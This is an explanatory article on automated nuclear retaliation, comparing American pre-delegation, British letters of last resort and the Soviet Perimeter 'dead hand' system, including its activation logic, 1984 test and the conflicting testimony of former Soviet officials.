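# Automated nuclear retaliation, from the Soviet Perimeter system to proposals for an AI dead hand

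## Nuclear retaliation and what makes it automatic

Automated nuclear retaliation is the use of machines to bring about a nuclear counter-attack after an enemy has killed a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. People usually call such a system a dead hand. The Soviet Union built the best-known one, Perimeter, during the Cold War, and some American strategists have since proposed a version that would use artificial intelligence. The word "automatic" can describe anything from a rocket that only relays an order a general has already given to a computer that would launch every weapon when no one is left alive to object.

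### Striking back without leaders

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable damage in return. According to Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, a country must be able to carry out its threat and must convince its adversaries that it is willing to. This requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A country couldn't retaliate if a surprise attack destroyed all its weapons. The United States therefore spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so that an attacker would have to destroy all of them at once to prevent retaliation.

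In theory, an attacker could prevent a second strike more easily by killing or cutting off the leaders who could order it than by destroying the weapons. This is called a decapitation strike. Surviving weapons still need an order to launch, and in the United States the president has the authority to give it. If a decapitation strike succeeded, hundreds of missiles might remain intact in their silos with nobody authorized to fire them.

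An attacker would be trying to break nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, rules and links through which a leader orders a launch. Estimates of the American system's size depend on who counts and how. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, while Larsen counts as many as 160 systems. Satellites detect a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it. Command posts at the Pentagon, in Omaha and aboard aircraft connect the president to the forces over phone lines, undersea cables, radio and satellites. Larsen summarizes the work of NC3 as understanding the situation, deciding what to do, and doing it.

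American planners hold this system to an "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever has happened to the network, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority.

These two demands conflict. Suppose every missile has a coded lock and only the president holds the code. This serves "never" very well, but it fails "always" if the president dies. If twenty generals also have the code, the missiles will probably get their order, but any of the generals could send it wrongly. Some improvements avoid this tradeoff. For example, a radio link that survives a nuclear blast helps "always" and barely weakens "never". Once a country has made all the improvements of this kind it can afford, it must choose how much of one demand to give up for the other. A dead hand gives up much of "never" if its sensors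 or rules are wrong.

### Three postures and the time each allows

How hard the choice bites depends on when a country plans to fire. Strategists distinguish three postures.

Pre-emption means firing first because leaders believe an enemy attack is about to start. No missile is in the air yet, so they have as long to decide as they think the enemy will wait, which could be days or less than an hour. They may be wrong about the attack, or fail to prevent it. The historian William Burr edits declassified records for the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington. In *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012), he notes that American war plans of the 1960s kept a pre-emptive option. He calls it dubious because enough Soviet weapons would probably have survived to do tremendous damage.

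Launch on warning means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. Here the clock is brutal. By 1957, as Cortino and Murphy recount, the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and the president does not get all of that time. A rough sum is:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − execution

If attacking missiles take thirty minutes to arrive, the president might have ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. This assumes five minutes to detect the missiles and cross-check them by radar, five to assess the attack and brief the president, and ten to send the order and launch the retaliatory missiles from their silos. If a submarine fires from near the coast and its missiles arrive in fifteen minutes, those steps take five minutes longer than the flight. The warheads would then land before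 the retaliatory missiles left, even if the president approved the launch at once. The thirty-minute flight time is based on a real figure, but the other times are illustrative.

The third posture, riding out an attack, means absorbing it and deciding afterwards. Leaders could take hours or days because they would not have to decide before the warheads landed. By then they would know that the attack was real, and they might know who had launched it. But someone with authority has to survive, along with a working link to the weapons, and Cortino and Murphy report that experts frequently doubt whether the American links would. Riding out is the safest posture against false alarms, but it is also the most vulnerable to decapitation, which is the weakness a dead hand is supposed to cover.

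### Six functions in a launch

A retaliatory launch after a decapitation strike involves six tasks, and a country can decide separately whether a person or a machine does each one.

1. **Detect the attack.** Machines do most of this everywhere, with satellites, radars and instruments that register nuclear explosions. People check the results if there is time.
2. **Judge that the leadership is gone.** Traditionally a person does this, by trying to reach the leaders and failing. A machine can do a crude version by registering that communications have gone silent.
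3. **Decide to retaliate.** This can be a president or a surviving commander. It can also be a rule that someone wrote before the war, which a machine then applies.
4. **Release the unlock codes.** The codes keep lower ranks from launching on their own. People normally hold them and pass them on, but a machine can store them and send them out with the order.
5. **Transmit the order.** People compose and send the message, and machines carry it. Either side of that can grow at the expense of the other.
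6. **Fire and guide the weapon.** Crews normally fire, and once a ballistic missile has left its silo, machinery guides it. Some newer Russian weapons would steer themselves for much longer.

The second job is harder than it looks because it requires knowing who the leadership is. Burr describes the notes of a March 1964 meeting at which President Johnson and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, went over the emergency orders. If commanders could not reach the president, they were to turn to the vice president, and then to the secretary of defence, Robert McNamara. The country had no vice president at the time, so the orders skipped the Speaker of the House, who was legally next in line. A machine built to detect a signal from the leadership would contain any similar mistake its designers had made.

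The sixth job also varies by weapon. Bombers have crews who can be recalled before they reach the target, while a ballistic missile can't be recalled after launch. Eisenhower-era orders, which survive with many deletions in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required the Atlantic commander to alert manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled on the way.

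Retaliation is automatic when weapons can launch without anyone making a positive decision to launch them after signs of an attack appear. A positive decision is a knowing act by someone who could refuse, and whose refusal would prevent the launch.

The timing clause matters because every such system involves human decisions, at least to build it and switch it on. But a general who switches on a dead hand during a crisis is deciding before an attack that may never happen, and cannot yet weigh any evidence of it. The definition also covers a false trigger, in which the system registers an attack when there has been none, because it requires only signs of an attack.

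Whether retaliation is automatic therefore depends on the third job, the decision. A system can use machines for the other five, including detection and transmission, and still leave the decision to a person.

### American pre-delegation

In pre-delegation, a leader authorizes lower commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons if the leadership is dead or out of reach. This keeps retaliation possible after a decapitation strike by increasing the number of people who can decide to launch.

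Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, traces the American practice to the mid-1950s, when President Eisenhower approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons for air defence over the United States. Broader instructions later named situations that could justify a commander acting without civilian approval, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. The authorised officers included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and of the European and Atlantic commands. Their authority lapsed as soon as they could reach the president or a successor.

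Eisenhower worried about the wording of the orders. In 1958 he told officials that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the text. It still left a large gap because, apart from its reference to missiles, it did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. Burr gives the example of a sudden Warsaw Pact invasion of West Germany that overwhelmed American troops without nuclear weapons, to which the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

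The orders to Strategic Air Command in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* assigned the first two jobs to a person. They required that a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact" occurred, confirmed through procedures the president had approved, and that communication with the Joint Chiefs was impossible. A designer might build similar conditions into a dead hand, but under these orders an officer had to judge whether they were met.

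By 1968 the standing orders were codenamed Furtherance. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) record that Secretary of Defence Clark Clifford told Johnson on 14 October that if the president was dead or missing and the country came under attack, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked. The orders prescribed a nuclear response even to a conventional attack, and a full one even to a small or accidental attack. Clifford asked for changes that would let commanders strike only one country, limit the response, and meet conventional force with conventional force. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

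Burr accurately describes the old orders as nearly automatic. A commander still had to act and could have refused, but the instructions already specified whom to hit and how hard, and both were badly chosen.

In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair (1993) called pre-delegation America's own version of the Soviet doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and more people holding launch authority. The comparison fits the trigger conditions well, since both arrangements wait for lost communications and nuclear explosions on home soil. It fits the decision itself less well, because a general who sees those signs can still conclude that something is wrong. Blair also wrote that the American and Russian militaries already held every code required to order an all-out attack, despite a widespread belief that they needed codes from their presidents. If so, the fourth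 job posed no physical barrier to a commander.

Nobody outside government knows how much pre-delegation remains. Blair presumed in 1993 that some form of it was still in effect, and President Clinton reportedly rolled it back at about that time. Burr wrote in 2012 that whether any form of it survived was still not public.

### A rocket that only passes on the message

The Emergency Rocket Communications System addressed a different weakness, that a president or general might survive and decide to retaliate but have no radio tower or telephone exchange left to send the order. Cortino and Murphy date the system's development to 1961. It was a command missile, a rocket that carries a radio transmitter and broadcasts launch orders from high altitude during its flight.

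The rocket took over only the fifth job, so by the definition above it was automatic only in transmission. People still decided whether to retaliate and had to launch the rocket, and staff in the operating centres received the codes and acted on them.

Perimeter used command missiles too. By Blair's account, the Soviet rockets would launch themselves on a radio command and then send the firing signal directly to the nuclear missiles, bypassing the local crews. In each case, the rocket's role is to transmit the order. Whether anyone can refuse depends on the steps before and after that, so a command missile is weak evidence that a country has automated the decision.

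### A letter in a safe

Britain's system for nuclear retaliation involves hardly any machinery. Each new prime minister handwrites letters to the captains of the country's four nuclear-missile submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. According to Forces News, the letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) calls writing them one of a new prime minister's least known and most important tasks. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

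The usual account gives the prime minister four options: retaliate, do not retaliate, place the submarine under American or Australian command, or leave the decision to the captain. The government has never confirmed that list. In *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders*, Pashby (2026) describes requesting it under freedom of information law. The Ministry of Defence, which had confirmed in 2015 that the letters exist, referred Pashby to the Cabinet Office, which replied that it held the information but would withhold it on national security grounds.

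The captain has to do the first two jobs alone, in a submarine that cannot contact Britain without giving away its position. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes an account in which one of the last tests is to check over several days whether BBC Radio 4's morning news programme has gone off the air. Britain's earlier Polaris submarines had a quicker procedure. In 1983, a captain could open an envelope from the head of the fleet after an evident nuclear attack or four hours without any naval transmission from Britain. That envelope held the conditions for opening the prime minister's envelope.

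Britain's letters of last resort are harder to classify under the definition than any other real case. If a letter orders retaliation, the person who chose it is probably dead and made the choice before knowing anything about the war. In that respect the order resembles the rule inside a dead hand. But the missiles launch only if the captain concludes that Britain has been destroyed and the crew knowingly carries out the launch. The crew could prevent the launch by holding back. Retaliation is therefore still a human decision, though an unusually large part of it is made in advance.

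### The cases side by side

A dead hand may have a duty crew, a few officers in a protected bunker whose part in the final step can be large or trivial. The American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine, an unstoppable device that would automatically destroy the world if anyone attacked its owner. He used it to test ideas about deterrence. In the table, "both" means that people and machines share the job.

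| Case | Detect attack | Judge leadership gone | Decide | Release codes | Transmit | Fire and guide | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American pre-delegation | Both | Person | Person: a commander under standing orders | Person | Both | Both | No |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System | Outside the system | Outside the system | Person | Person | Machine | Both | In transmission only |
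| British letters of last resort | Person | Person | Person: prime minister in advance, captain on the day | Person, on board | Not needed | Both | No |
| Launch on warning with a human decision | Both | Does not arise | Person | Person | Both | Both | No |
| Dead hand with a duty crew | Machine | Machine | Crew, if it can refuse; otherwise a preset rule | Machine | Machine | Machine | Yes, unless the crew can refuse |
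| Dead hand without a duty crew | Machine | Machine | Preset rule | Machine | Machine | Machine | Yes |
| Kahn's doomsday machine | Machine | Not needed | Preset rule | Not needed | Machine | Machine, with no target to find | Yes, and nobody can stop it |

Launch on warning counts as human-controlled because nothing is fired unless the president orders it. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles may be under more pressure than anyone else in the table. But that haste is a separate danger from automation, and a country could have either one without the other.

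The row for a dead hand with a duty crew has no single answer because it depends on what the crew does. Blair wrote that the Soviet system needed only a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", with the rest totally automated. If one of those procedures releases the launch order, and the officers know this and can decline, the system includes a human decision. If the crew only keeps the equipment running and the order would go out regardless, the system is fully automatic.

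### How much the person in the loop can know or refuse

Governments and analysts call the safeguard against all this a human in the loop, meaning that nothing fires unless a person actively decides to fire it. Cortino and Murphy explain the premise as keeping humans the authoritative and morally responsible decision-makers on lethal force. At a minimum, this rules out the last two rows of the table, but it leaves a great deal open.

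How much protection a person adds to a nuclear launch system depends on what that person knows. A crew in a missile silo can check that a launch message is genuine, but not whether the war is real. A British submarine captain may have days to listen, but would hear mostly silence. An officer on duty in a dead-hand bunker might see only a panel of lights fed by the same sensors that would drive a fully automatic system. If those sensors are wrong, the officer will be misled too and will add very little protection. An independent source of information, even a slow one, would make the officer a better safeguard.

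How automatic retaliation is also depends on how far the person in the loop can refuse. Commanders under the old Furtherance orders were formally in the loop, but their instructions gave them no approved way to spare China if the Soviet Union had attacked alone. A commander who wanted to do so would have had to disobey a president who was probably dead. Officers train to carry out valid orders, so they have little freedom to refuse if the only way to do it is mutiny. That freedom is also quite hard for outsiders to measure, because a country can describe its launch procedure truthfully and leave out what happens to an officer who refuses.

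Whether retaliation is automatic also depends on what happens if nobody intervenes. A system that registers an attack and launches after, say, ten minutes unless an officer cancels the launch is automatic, even if the officer is trained, awake, fully informed and has real power to stop it. If the officer had a heart attack during the countdown, the missiles would still launch.

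## How the Soviet Perimeter system was built to work

The Soviet Union had the same weakness that led Eisenhower to pre-delegate launch authority, but it rejected his solution. Blair (2014) wrote that letting generals launch on their own authority was anathema in a top-down political culture. The Soviets instead dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter.

Central control left the Soviet Union especially exposed to a decapitation strike. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book edited by the Russian arms analyst Pavel Podvig, describes this as a flaw that the Soviet system had to work around.

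### Fear of a first strike

In 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, a secret order on how the United States would fight a long nuclear war. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the order targeted the Soviet leadership. He told Daily Kos (2009) that, according to top Pentagon officials, Washington leaked that part so the leaders would know they were targets.

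Late in 1983 the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Hoffman told Daily Kos that the Kremlin feared the missiles could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), in Wired, says Soviet planners assumed they would have 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. On either figure, a leader would have had a few minutes at most once officers had checked the warning. Soviet records suggest the fear was more than propaganda. In the third quarter of 1983, a high-level commission on the arms industry held about twenty meetings on the Pershings and none on President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space.

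American submarines could also fire from close range. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that the early-warning system could detect submarine launches from only certain parts of the oceans. Where satellites could not detect a launch, ground radars had to confirm the attack alone, and they might need to track the missiles for longer to do so. The older submarine missiles were accurate enough to hit cities but not hardened bunkers. Trident II, which could threaten bunkers, reached the American fleet only in 1990, so it was still a future threat when Perimeter was being designed.

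These American moves can't explain why the project began, because Soviet designers won approval to start work in 1974, according to Hoffman, six years before Carter's directive and nine before the first Pershing II arrived in Germany. The designers set out to solve the narrower problem of how to send a launch order once explosions had destroyed the usual links. The American Emergency Rocket Communications System addressed the same problem. The later American moves probably did more to shape the other half of Perimeter, which dealt with the loss of the leaders themselves.

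The leaders' health added to the worry. Konstantin Chernenko, who took power in February 1984, had advanced emphysema and struggled to read a speech aloud. Hoffman reports that the designers wanted to spare someone that frail from having to make a sudden decision about nuclear war. A leader who was unsure about a warning could switch Perimeter on and leave the decision to whoever survived. Some insiders later described this as a way to restrain Soviet leaders.

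### Builders, dates and the main witness

The Yuzhnoye Design Bureau in Ukraine, one of the main Soviet missile builders, designed the command missile. A design bureau at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute made its electronics. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin ran the project for the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service in charge of land-based nuclear missiles.

Perimeter's designers could build on earlier work to automate launch orders. Hoffman describes how, in the early 1960s, a duty officer who received a code word had to cut open a sealed packet with scissors. In drills, some officers' hands shook so badly that they lost minutes, and headquarters had no way to cancel an order. A system called Signal, ready by 1967, could send thirteen fixed commands and a cancellation, but crews still had to operate the weapons. Its successor in the mid-1970s, Signal-M, was the first to include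 a button that could launch missiles remotely. Perimeter needed remote launch because a rocket flying overhead could only fire missiles that didn't need a crew.

Bypassing crews also removed doubt about whether they would obey orders. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent every rocket division a false order to raise its alert level. Most duty officers disobeyed and telephoned their superiors to ask whether the order was genuine, and only one lieutenant colonel put his unit on alert.

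Sources disagree about whether Perimeter entered service in 1985 or 1986. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, a weakly sourced article, reports that the designers finished the command missile by March 1982, after checking that the equipment could withstand stronger nuclear effects than the military had specified. It dates the start of combat duty to January 1985, and Hoffman and Thompson also give 1985. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website. Flight tests of the command missile reportedly ran from 1979 to 1986, so the ministry may be counting from the end of testing.

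Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter's workings comes from Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist in the rocket forces. According to Hoffman's obituary of him, carried by West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich spent ten days in November 1983 in a waterlogged tunnel in the Ural Mountains, trying to get a radio signal out through the rock. He succeeded, which meant that commanders could run a nuclear war from a bunker there, codenamed Grot. Two months later the rocket forces moved him to Perimeter, which was entering its last year of testing.

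Yarynich shared details with Blair in the early 1990s and published a book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, through Blair's organisation in 2003. He also spoke at length to Hoffman and Thompson. The chapter in Podvig's book relies mainly on Blair and also cites Yarynich. These accounts may therefore agree only because they share Yarynich as a source. However, American officials corroborated key details for Blair, and two other Soviet insiders confirmed to Thompson that the system existed.

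### From activation to launch

Perimeter was meant to lie semi-dormant in peacetime. In a crisis, according to Blair, the General Staff, the highest military body, would activate it from an underground war room in Moscow by sending what he called a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker 40 miles to the south. Hoffman writes that the order might also have come from Grot, and that the switching mechanism is unknown. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* adds that the supreme commander, the country's leader, had to authorise this type of retaliation beforehand. These accounts are compatible if the leader gave permission and the General Staff sent the message.

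The message also contained part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff normally held back. According to Blair, the radio station could then order a launch on its own if a nuclear attack followed. Activation therefore removed the codes as a safeguard, possibly before any warhead had landed, and left only the remaining conditions and the crew to prevent a launch.

Sensors would then monitor for nuclear explosions. Hoffman lists instruments for light, radioactivity, seismic shocks and overpressure, the jump in air pressure from a blast wave. Thompson gives the same list without light. Combining several measurements makes sense because most other events produce only some of these effects. An earthquake, for example, shakes the ground without raising radiation levels.

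The location of the sensors is less clear. Blair wrote of explosions near the radio station, while *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* refers to explosions anywhere on national territory. If Blair is right, an attack that hit only missile fields in Siberia would not have met the condition.

The equipment also checked whether the leadership could still communicate, but the sources disagree about whose communications had to be lost. Blair and Thompson say the General Staff's. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, from Podvig's book, says the supreme commander's, and Hoffman mentions both military and political leaders. These accounts lead to different outcomes if a strike killed the general secretary but left the General Staff's war room intact. In Thompson's account, Perimeter would not have triggered retaliation because generals could still order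 it, whereas in the account from Podvig's book, the strike would have met the communication condition.

If the line was dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a buried concrete sphere, which Hoffman says was deep enough to survive a nuclear attack on the surface. He told Daily Kos that there were three or four officers, in a small town outside Moscow. Experienced senior officers might have joined them in a crisis, but in a surprise attack only the regular, fairly junior shift would probably have been there. Sources disagree on whether this crew had a real choice or just carried out a procedure.

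Blair wrote that the apparatus would then assemble the launch order, including unlock codes, and transmit it through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away. Low-frequency radio waves travel well along the ground and penetrate some way into soil, so the antenna did not have to be exposed to the blast.

The command missiles at those sites would record the instructions and launch themselves. According to Blair, they were in silos built for the Soviet intercontinental missile known in the West as the SS-17, and on mobile launchers for the newer SS-25. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists converted SS-17s and medium-range SS-20s as the earlier types, which SS-25s later replaced. The command missiles looked like ordinary missiles from the outside, which Hoffman says was meant to fool satellites.

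Each command missile would broadcast the launch order and codes to the nuclear missiles below as it flew. Blair and Hoffman wrote that the flight would last about 30 minutes, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says the broadcast would last 20 to 50 minutes. The flight paths crossed every nuclear missile field in the Soviet Union, including those in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Blair wrote that even truck-mounted missiles would then fire automatically. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the order too, directly or through relay stations.

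The Soviets built the system even though it had one main technical drawback, which was that it was slow. A command missile needed half an hour to finish its flight, and an enemy that kept firing could destroy many of the remaining missiles in that time.

### The four conditions

Thompson, drawing on Yarynich, sets out the logic as four if/then propositions. Written as a procedure, they are:

1. If someone has switched the system on, monitor the sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. Otherwise do nothing.
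2. If the sensors indicate an explosion, check for a working link to the General Staff's war room.
3. If a link works, wait. If there are no further signs of attack within a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, shut down.
4. If there is no working link, transfer launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker.

In Thompson's version, the machine checked the links only after registering an explosion, so a broken link alone would not have been enough for it to hand over to the officers. Hoffman describes a shorter checklist with no waiting period, in which the officers themselves check for activation, lost contact and nuclear detonations.

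The following times illustrate how Perimeter would work in a real strike on Moscow. At minute 0, early-warning radars report missiles ten minutes away. At minute 4, the leader, unsure whether the report is true, permits the General Staff to activate Perimeter. This is the only decision the leader has to make, and it is not an order to launch. At minute 10, warheads destroy the Kremlin and the war room, killing the leader. The sensors register the explosions, the system finds no working link, and the bunker crew receives launch authority. If the officers go ahead at minute 15, the command missiles take off soon afterwards and broadcast until about minute 45.

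Someone still had to decide to activate Perimeter before the missiles arrived. Otherwise, the first condition would have failed and the system would have done nothing, however many warheads had landed. Perimeter therefore did not fully solve the problem of an attack without warning. To be sure of retaliation, the leadership would have had to activate it early in a crisis and leave it on.

Suppose Perimeter is on during a crisis and a nuclear weapon explodes at a base in the Urals, perhaps by accident. The sensors register the explosion, but the links to the General Staff's war room still work. The system waits for 30 minutes (again an illustrative figure), detects nothing more and shuts down without giving the bunker crew authority to launch. The country's leaders can still order retaliation through normal channels if they conclude the explosion was an attack. If a second explosion cut the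 last link at minute 20, the fourth condition would be met and authority would pass to the crew.

An earlier design also used a timer, but the end of the waiting period led to a launch rather than a shutdown, as in Thompson's version. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the leader could have activated this earlier design on the first warning of an attack. The command missiles would then have launched automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time, so even a recognised false alarm could have led to a launch if the order did not get through. The Soviets apparently never deployed this design because they feared they might be unable to stop it.

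### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union held an exercise of Perimeter in which two long-range missiles took off 40 minutes apart. American intelligence tracked the missiles, but the launches looked like an unremarkable test. Blair revealed the link to Perimeter nine years later, and Hoffman added details from Yarynich, who watched the reports come in.

The exercise began in Leningrad, where the design bureau simulated the General Staff's command post. The General Staff sent the activation message from there to a low-frequency radio station in the Moscow area. The station transmitted a launch order to a command missile at Kapustin Yar, a test range near the Volga in southern Russia. The missile flew east towards Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan, broadcasting the order all the way. Receivers across the country monitored the signal, and Yarynich saw that it was strong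 in some places and weaker in others.

One receiver was on an SS-18, a giant intercontinental missile at the Tyuratam range in Kazakhstan. In a war it would have launched immediately, but according to Hoffman, officials held it back because they suspected that American satellites were watching. It then flew across the country and hit a target area on the Kamchatka Peninsula, on the Pacific coast. A missile would normally take about 15 minutes to fly the roughly 2,000 kilometres from Kapustin Yar to Lake Balkhash, so the delay probably explains most of the 40-minute gap.

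The test covered the chain from activation to the launch of a distant missile. Neither Blair nor Hoffman mentions a trial of the explosion sensors or the link check during it. The test's success is therefore good evidence that Perimeter could deliver an order, but very little evidence that it could determine whether the Soviet Union was under nuclear attack.

The sources also disagree about which rocket carried the transmitter. Blair identified it as an SS-20, while Military Review names the 15A11, a command missile that engineers adapted from the SS-17. Both types served in Perimeter at some point. Kapustin Yar was the SS-20's usual test range, which slightly favours Blair's account.

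## Whether Perimeter left the last decision to people, and whether it still runs

The 1984 exercise showed that Perimeter could carry a launch order across the Soviet Union, but not who or what would give that order in a war. Soviet archives for those years are mostly closed, so the answer depends on the memories of a few retired officials, who contradict each other and sometimes themselves.

### Four interviews in Moscow

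In 1990 John Hines, a former American army officer who had specialised in the Soviet military, began interviewing the generals, weapons designers and party officials behind Soviet nuclear policy. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, printed the interview records. Hines drew conclusions from them in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). Four of the interviews covered the Dead Hand in some detail.

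On 10 December 1992, Hines asked Korobushin, the general who had run the Perimeter project, whether Carter's Directive 59 had affected thinking in the General Staff. Korobushin answered that the directive would have been futile, because a system already in place would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and was to be activated only in a crisis.

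Four days later Hines raised the subject with General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chiefs of the General Staff on doctrine. Danilevich first said the Soviets had built a command missile that would launch once seismic readings indicated a massive strike. But when Hines asked about retaliation after the leadership was dead, Danilevich said that kind of automation was dangerous because it could start a nuclear war by accident, and that the Soviets had rejected the idea without developing it in practice. The recording is unclear where he seems to say that nobody was building such a system.

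Danilevich also thought the question had lost its importance. Better early warning gave a whole group of leaders time to confer, and mobile missiles and submarines would survive to retaliate anyway.

Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Communist Party department that oversaw the arms industry, gave the most technical account in June 1993. He described two ways to launch the command missiles. Leaders could order the launch if they had decided to retaliate but the enemy warheads would land too soon for normal procedures. Alternatively, someone at the centre could "unblock" a lock that normally prevented firing. Each command missile would then be controlled by its own automatic trigger, connected to sensors for light, seismic shock, radiation and atmospheric density. Kataev stressed that leaders would unblock the system only in an extreme situation, expecting to be dead by the time the missiles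 fired. In this mode, they made their decision before the attack, and nobody had to confirm it afterwards.

Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute, contradicted much of this in September 1993. Hines and colleagues recorded him as saying that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger, and that the institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized". Nine months before Surikov gave this account, Korobushin had told Hines that the system was in place.

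### What each witness could have known

Korobushin had spent ten years as first deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces and was responsible for their control systems, so he was in the best position of the four to know what equipment the Soviets had fielded. But he was also telling an American that an American strategy would have failed, which gave him a strong reason to make the system sound unstoppable. Hines recalled that Korobushin revealed it "somewhat spontaneously and with anger". The surviving record is a summary from notes, not a transcript. The remark about the button ends an answer about what would happen once all the leaders were dead, so Korobushin may have meant only that no leader had to push it.

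Kataev seems to support Korobushin, but the two accounts are not independent. The December interview took place in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. In another conversation, he said that his department developed new weapons, organised their production and transferred them to the forces, but that its specialists had no control over what the army did with them afterwards. He would therefore have known more about designs going through approval than about how officers on duty operated the finished system.

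Surikov had less to gain from his story, since a designer who wants to impress a foreigner does not usually volunteer that a general rejected his project. But his institute did not build Perimeter, which came from design bureaus in Ukraine and Leningrad, so he could be entirely right about his own trigger and still know little about Perimeter. The date of the rejection is also uncertain. Hines inferred that it came while Akhromeev was chief of the General Staff, from September 1984 to 1988. Perimeter entered service in 1985 or 1986, so Surikov may have been proposing either a part of the original system or a later addition.

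Danilevich worked directly for Akhromeev in those years, so his account is a useful check on Surikov's. He described the General Staff's refusal nine months before Surikov did. He may have wanted to make the General Staff look prudent, and he worked less closely with the hardware than Korobushin. Hines asked another general, Iurii Kirshin, whether Danilevich or Korobushin would be better informed. Kirshin chose Danilevich and said that Korobushin, though technically very knowledgeable, might not know the context of the orders he carried out. But Hines had asked about nuclear doctrine, so Kirshin's answer is a good reason to trust Danilevich on what the General Staff decided but little reason to prefer him on what was in the silos.

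Hines concluded that the Soviets had very probably deployed the command missiles by the mid-to-late 1970s, some years before the dates most other sources give for Perimeter. Hines also concluded that the automatic trigger had probably reached the design stage and possibly prototype testing, but that it was unclear whether the Soviets had ever fully deployed it. Blair and the military historian Steven Zaloga disagree and hold that Perimeter went into operation with an automatic trigger, according to the introduction to the published study, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

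### The crew in the bunker

None of Hines's four witnesses mentioned a duty crew. The account of officers in the buried sphere comes from Blair and Yarynich, and from writers who talked to them.

Yarynich gave his clearest statement on the crew to Thompson in 2009, when he said that if there were explosions and all communications were broken, the people in the facility "can" launch, underlining the word. He also said that before 1985 Soviet designers had produced several systems that could retaliate without any human involvement, and that the high command had rejected all of them. His account agrees with those of Surikov and Danilevich, although he came from a different part of the Soviet military.

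Yarynich was not a neutral source. He had helped to build Perimeter, was proud of it, and wanted Russia to publicise it as a deterrent. He mentioned the crew when Thompson asked what would happen if the system failed, and that is when a builder would most want to point to a human safeguard. He also admitted that he wasn't sure what the officers would operate. He said the button might have been replaced by a key or some other secure switch, because the Russians kept upgrading the system.

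Blair described a much smaller role for the crew, with a small team carrying out mechanical procedures while everything else ran automatically. His description appeared in a newspaper article that urged both countries to take their missiles off alert, and an alarming account of the machine helped that argument. The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists consulted by the New York Times thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

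Blair's version is also not independent of Yarynich's, since Yarynich was one of his sources, as the physicist Frank von Hippel recalls in the *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2023). The two versions may be compatible, because turning a key is a mechanical procedure that an officer can still decline to perform. Whether Perimeter meets the definition of automatic retaliation depends on whether the launch would have gone ahead if the crew had done nothing. Yarynich's "can" implies that it would not have, while Blair did not say either way.

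Most of the testimony is consistent if the Soviets fielded a system in which sensors and a check on communications would pass launch authority to a crew, and rejected one in which the sensors would fire the command missiles directly. Surikov and Danilevich would then have been describing the rejected design, and Yarynich the fielded one. Korobushin could have run the crewed system while advising Akhromeev against removing the crew.

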